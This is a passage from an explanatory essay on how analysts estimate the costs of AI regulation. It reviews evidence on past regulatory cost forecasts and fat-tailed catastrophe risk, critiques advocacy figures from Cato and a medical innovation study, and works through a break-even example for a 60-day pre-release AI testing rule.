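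Delays can also accumulate, for example when a rule slows the research behind each new model. An estimate based on one late release would leave out the accumulated delay.

Rules may also deter start-ups, which are less able to afford compliance. An estimate based on existing companies' sales can't include products from start-ups that never formed.

A rule can also affect people outside the place that adopts it. Levine (2025), in the Cato Institute's *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*, describes a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies design their products to meet California's rules because its market is large. If a developer delays a model everywhere to meet a Californian rule, an estimate that covers only Californians omits almost nine-tenths of the Americans affected. But a common standard could save money if it replaced several sets of tests.

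### How accurate were past forecasts?

Counting these reasons can't show which errors are larger. In the best direct test, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. They called a forecast accurate if it was within about 25 per cent of the actual cost. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. The other 11 forecasts were either accurate or impossible to judge.

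Many rules cost less than expected because they achieved less. The 1999 version of the study cites a 1976 rule on coke ovens, which release toxic fumes. Companies spent far less than the forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply. In other cases, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, which helped cut sulphur dioxide emissions by about two million tons without any action by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

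Harrington and colleagues found that, by contrast, forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution were too low about as often as they were too high for rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency. But forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Companies subject to the sulphur dioxide permits found cheaper methods than regulators had expected. They blended low-sulphur coal into their fuel, and their scrubbers, which clean exhaust gases, removed about 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide instead of the predicted 80 to 85 per cent.

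Later checks also suggest that cost forecasts tend to be too high, but the evidence is thin. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, compared forecast and actual costs for eight federal rules. Six forecasts were too high and two were too low. Five of the six overestimates were for household appliance energy standards, so they may reflect one repeated mistake. Forecasts of benefits were also too high in ten cases and too low in six.

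One of the two underestimates was very large. The EPA required fuel companies to use more biofuel, and expected advanced biofuels to develop in time. They didn't, and the price of the credits that companies used to comply rose to as much as 15 times the agency's cost estimate.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. But only a few of the studies measured a rule's total cost. Researchers also tend to study rules for power plants, which publish unusually detailed data, so the results may not represent regulation as a whole.

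### Why the result may not apply to delay

These studies give some reason to expect forecasts of compliance costs to be too high. But they mostly measure what companies spend on things like filters and scrubbers, and provide little evidence of what customers lose when a product arrives late.

Engineers can find a cheaper filter, but they can't shorten a compulsory 60-day wait. The developer can only reduce its effect, for example by using the time for work it would otherwise have done later.

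Faster progress also tends to lower the cost of complying with a rule and raise the cost of delay. Complying with the biofuel rule would have been cheaper if biofuels had developed on schedule. But if AI improves quickly, each month of delay keeps users from a larger improvement. An analyst who is too optimistic about technology will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of compliance and overestimate the cost of delay.

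Forecasts may also have been too high partly because the rules took years to write. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies used the two years before a rule on ozone-destroying chemicals to look for substitutes. If regulators had imposed the rule immediately, the actual cost would probably have been closer to the forecast. Governments may have to write rules for AI much faster, which would give developers less time to prepare.

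### Harms with no agreed probability

An estimate can mislead even if every number in it is right. Analysts can use surveys and sales to estimate what users lose during a delay, but there is no agreed figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they may leave that risk out. Readers can then easily treat the omitted risk as zero.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that extreme outcomes are more likely than they look when people are unsure how much outcomes vary. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and an analyst knows its standard deviation, which measures their spread. The chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is then about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from only five past results, the chance rises to about 1 in 500, because the true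 spread may be much wider than those five suggest. Statisticians call this higher chance of extreme results a "fat tail".

Rare disasters can then account for most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster costing at least $10 billion, a 1 per cent chance of one costing at least $100 billion, and so on, with the chance falling tenfold each time the loss rises tenfold. Each tenfold rise in the maximum loss adds about $2.3 billion to the expected loss. If no disaster can cost more than $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $5.6 billion. If the maximum is $3,400 trillion, the value of all American lives at $10 million each, the expected loss is about $14 billion, and an analyst who ignored everything above $1 trillion would miss more than half of that loss.

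In Weitzman's model, the expected harm can be infinite because people would give up almost anything to avoid losing their last means of survival. He concluded that analysts who leave out this kind of uncertainty should bear the burden of proof.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only with fat tails and strong aversion to risk. The shape of the tail matters a great deal. If the chance in the example fell a hundredfold with each tenfold larger loss, the expected loss would be about $2 billion, and disasters above $1 trillion would account for only 1 per cent of it. Nobody has the data to say which pattern fits AI. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, still thought it implausible that rare disasters would make little difference to the analysis.

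Waiting can also cause extreme losses. If a delay postpones a cure for ageing, or leaves humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI could have stopped, its cost has a fat tail too. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour either speed or delay.

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling raised a related concern about numbers that people repeat without stating the assumptions behind them. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a table of what federal rules cost for each life they saved. The figures ran from $100,000 to $72 billion, and critics of regulation cited them for years to argue that many rules were absurdly expensive.

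In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Heinzerling showed that the highest figures depended heavily on Morrall's choices. He had replaced some agencies' estimates of risk with much lower ones and discounted future lives at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts as preventing only 0.15 of a death today, so each life saved appears nearly seven times as expensive. The list also included rules that never took effect. Cost per life saved also omits the benefits of preventing illness or protecting wildlife.

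*Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (Donohue, 1999) defends discounting. The usual argument is that without it, an agency could always justify putting off a rule. Suppose $10 million can save one life today. Invested at 3 per cent, the money doubles in about 24 years and could then save two lives. If future lives count as much as present ones, the agency should wait, and 24 years later it would have the same reason to wait again. This is a good argument for some discounting, but it doesn't justify a rate as high as 10 per cent or the lower estimates of risk.

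### Two estimates that advocates use

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Levine's paper to argue against strict state and local rules for AI. Levine is right that products nobody builds are a cost, but the paper doesn't estimate that cost for any rule. It cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise global GDP by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years. Those forecasts cover everything AI might add, and a rule would delay or destroy only part of it.

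The cost depends heavily on how much of the gain the rule delays. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so a 5 per cent gain would be worth about $1.6 trillion a year. A rule that delayed the whole gain by a month would cost about $130 billion. If it delayed only a twentieth of the gain, it would cost about $6.5 billion.

Levine also argues that regulation is a key reason Europe trails the United States in technology, noting that the seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones and that American start-ups received 165 per cent more venture capital in 2023. But American companies were far ahead before the EU's main privacy law took effect in 2018, and Europe also has more languages and less venture capital for reasons unrelated to technology rules. A better test would measure how the gap changed after each law, as Grabowski and colleagues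 did for American and British drugs. Levine also says the EU's AI Act is discouraging launches, though the best-documented delays came from privacy and competition law.

In *Estimating the Full Value of Medical Innovation*, Philipson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) value treatments for HIV, heart disease, breast cancer and obesity at $167.5 trillion over 30 years. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has the study on its website. The $167.5 trillion is the value of having the treatments at all. Delaying all of them by one year would have cost about a thirtieth as much, or $5.6 trillion, even if patients lost the whole year's benefit.

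Obesity drugs account for more than half of the total. The study values their health benefits between 2021 and 2050 at $94.4 trillion, most of which is a forecast. It assumes that each person who starts the drugs gains 0.8 years of life, although patients at first stay on them for only about two years on average. Yet it assumes that savings on medical care end when treatment stops. If patients needed 20 years of treatment to gain the full 0.8 years, the benefit for those starting in 2025 would be about $135 billion instead of $1.35 trillion.

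The breast cancer figures have a counterfactual problem. The study reports that life expectancy after diagnosis rose by seven years between 1991 and 2020, and attributes much of the improvement in survival to chemotherapy. But it also assumes that the average age at diagnosis fell by 2.5 years and that women's general life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. With both held at their 1991 values, better five-year survival adds only 1.9 years. Most of the seven years reflects diagnosis at a younger age and longer lives generally.

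The total also counts $2 trillion twice, because it includes both income tax and the extra earnings that workers would use to pay it. The value of a life-year is $558,812, which is close to the figures that American agencies use but several times the $100,000 used for the best-known results of Philipson's 2005 study. At $100,000, the health gains would be about $28 trillion instead of $155 trillion.

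Some of the study's omissions make its total too low. For example, the study leaves out improvements in patients' quality of life and covers only four diseases. But its assumptions about obesity drugs raise the total enough to outweigh many such omissions.

Analysts who favour slowing AI can make similar mistakes. For example, Gan's estimates of how much a slowdown would improve safety rely on a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that forecasters gave as an illustration.

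### Better ways to report an estimate

Analysts can make these errors easier to see, though they can't remove them all. Suppose a government is considering a 60-day test before the release of a new AI model. A useful estimate would start with what would happen without the rule. If the developer would have spent 20 to 45 of those days on its own tests, the rule adds only 15 to 40 days. The analyst should also say whether the scenario without the rule includes accidents, and whether users could switch to another model.

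The next step is to count both kinds of mistake. In the table, the test has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model for a year. The disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | 15 days | 40 days |
| Value of the new model over the old one, per year | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected cost of the delay | $0.08 billion | $2.2 billion |
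| Expected cost of wrongly blocking the model | $0.04 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total cost | $0.12 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fall in the chance of disaster needed to break even | 0.12 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points |

The range is wide. The value of the new model varies tenfold, while the length of the delay varies less than threefold. The analyst should therefore first study how much users gain from new models, where better evidence would help most.

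The break-even value lets people use the estimate without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. Someone who thinks the test would lower that probability by five percentage points should support it across the whole range, and someone who thinks it would lower it by 0.01 points should oppose it. If the test wrongly approves half of the dangerous models, the probability of disaster without it must be at least 0.24 per cent for the test to break even on the low estimate, and at least 5.2 per cent on the high one.

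Someone should also check the estimate after the rule takes effect. The federal road safety agency regularly checks its past rules, but the EPA rarely does, according to *Regulatory Policy*. Agencies have little reason to look for their own mistakes, and the data may no longer exist by the time an outsider asks. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) therefore recommends deciding what to measure, and how, when a government adopts a rule. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that some rules provide for relief if compliance costs far more than expected. An AI testing rule could do the same, and regulators could use the measurements planned at adoption to decide when to grant relief.

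For AI, developers could record when each model was ready, when its tests ended and when it went on sale, along with any projects they abandoned and why. Researchers could then compare these dates with launch dates in countries without the rule. They would especially need the date when the model was ready, because without it they couldn't tell how much of the wait the rule caused.
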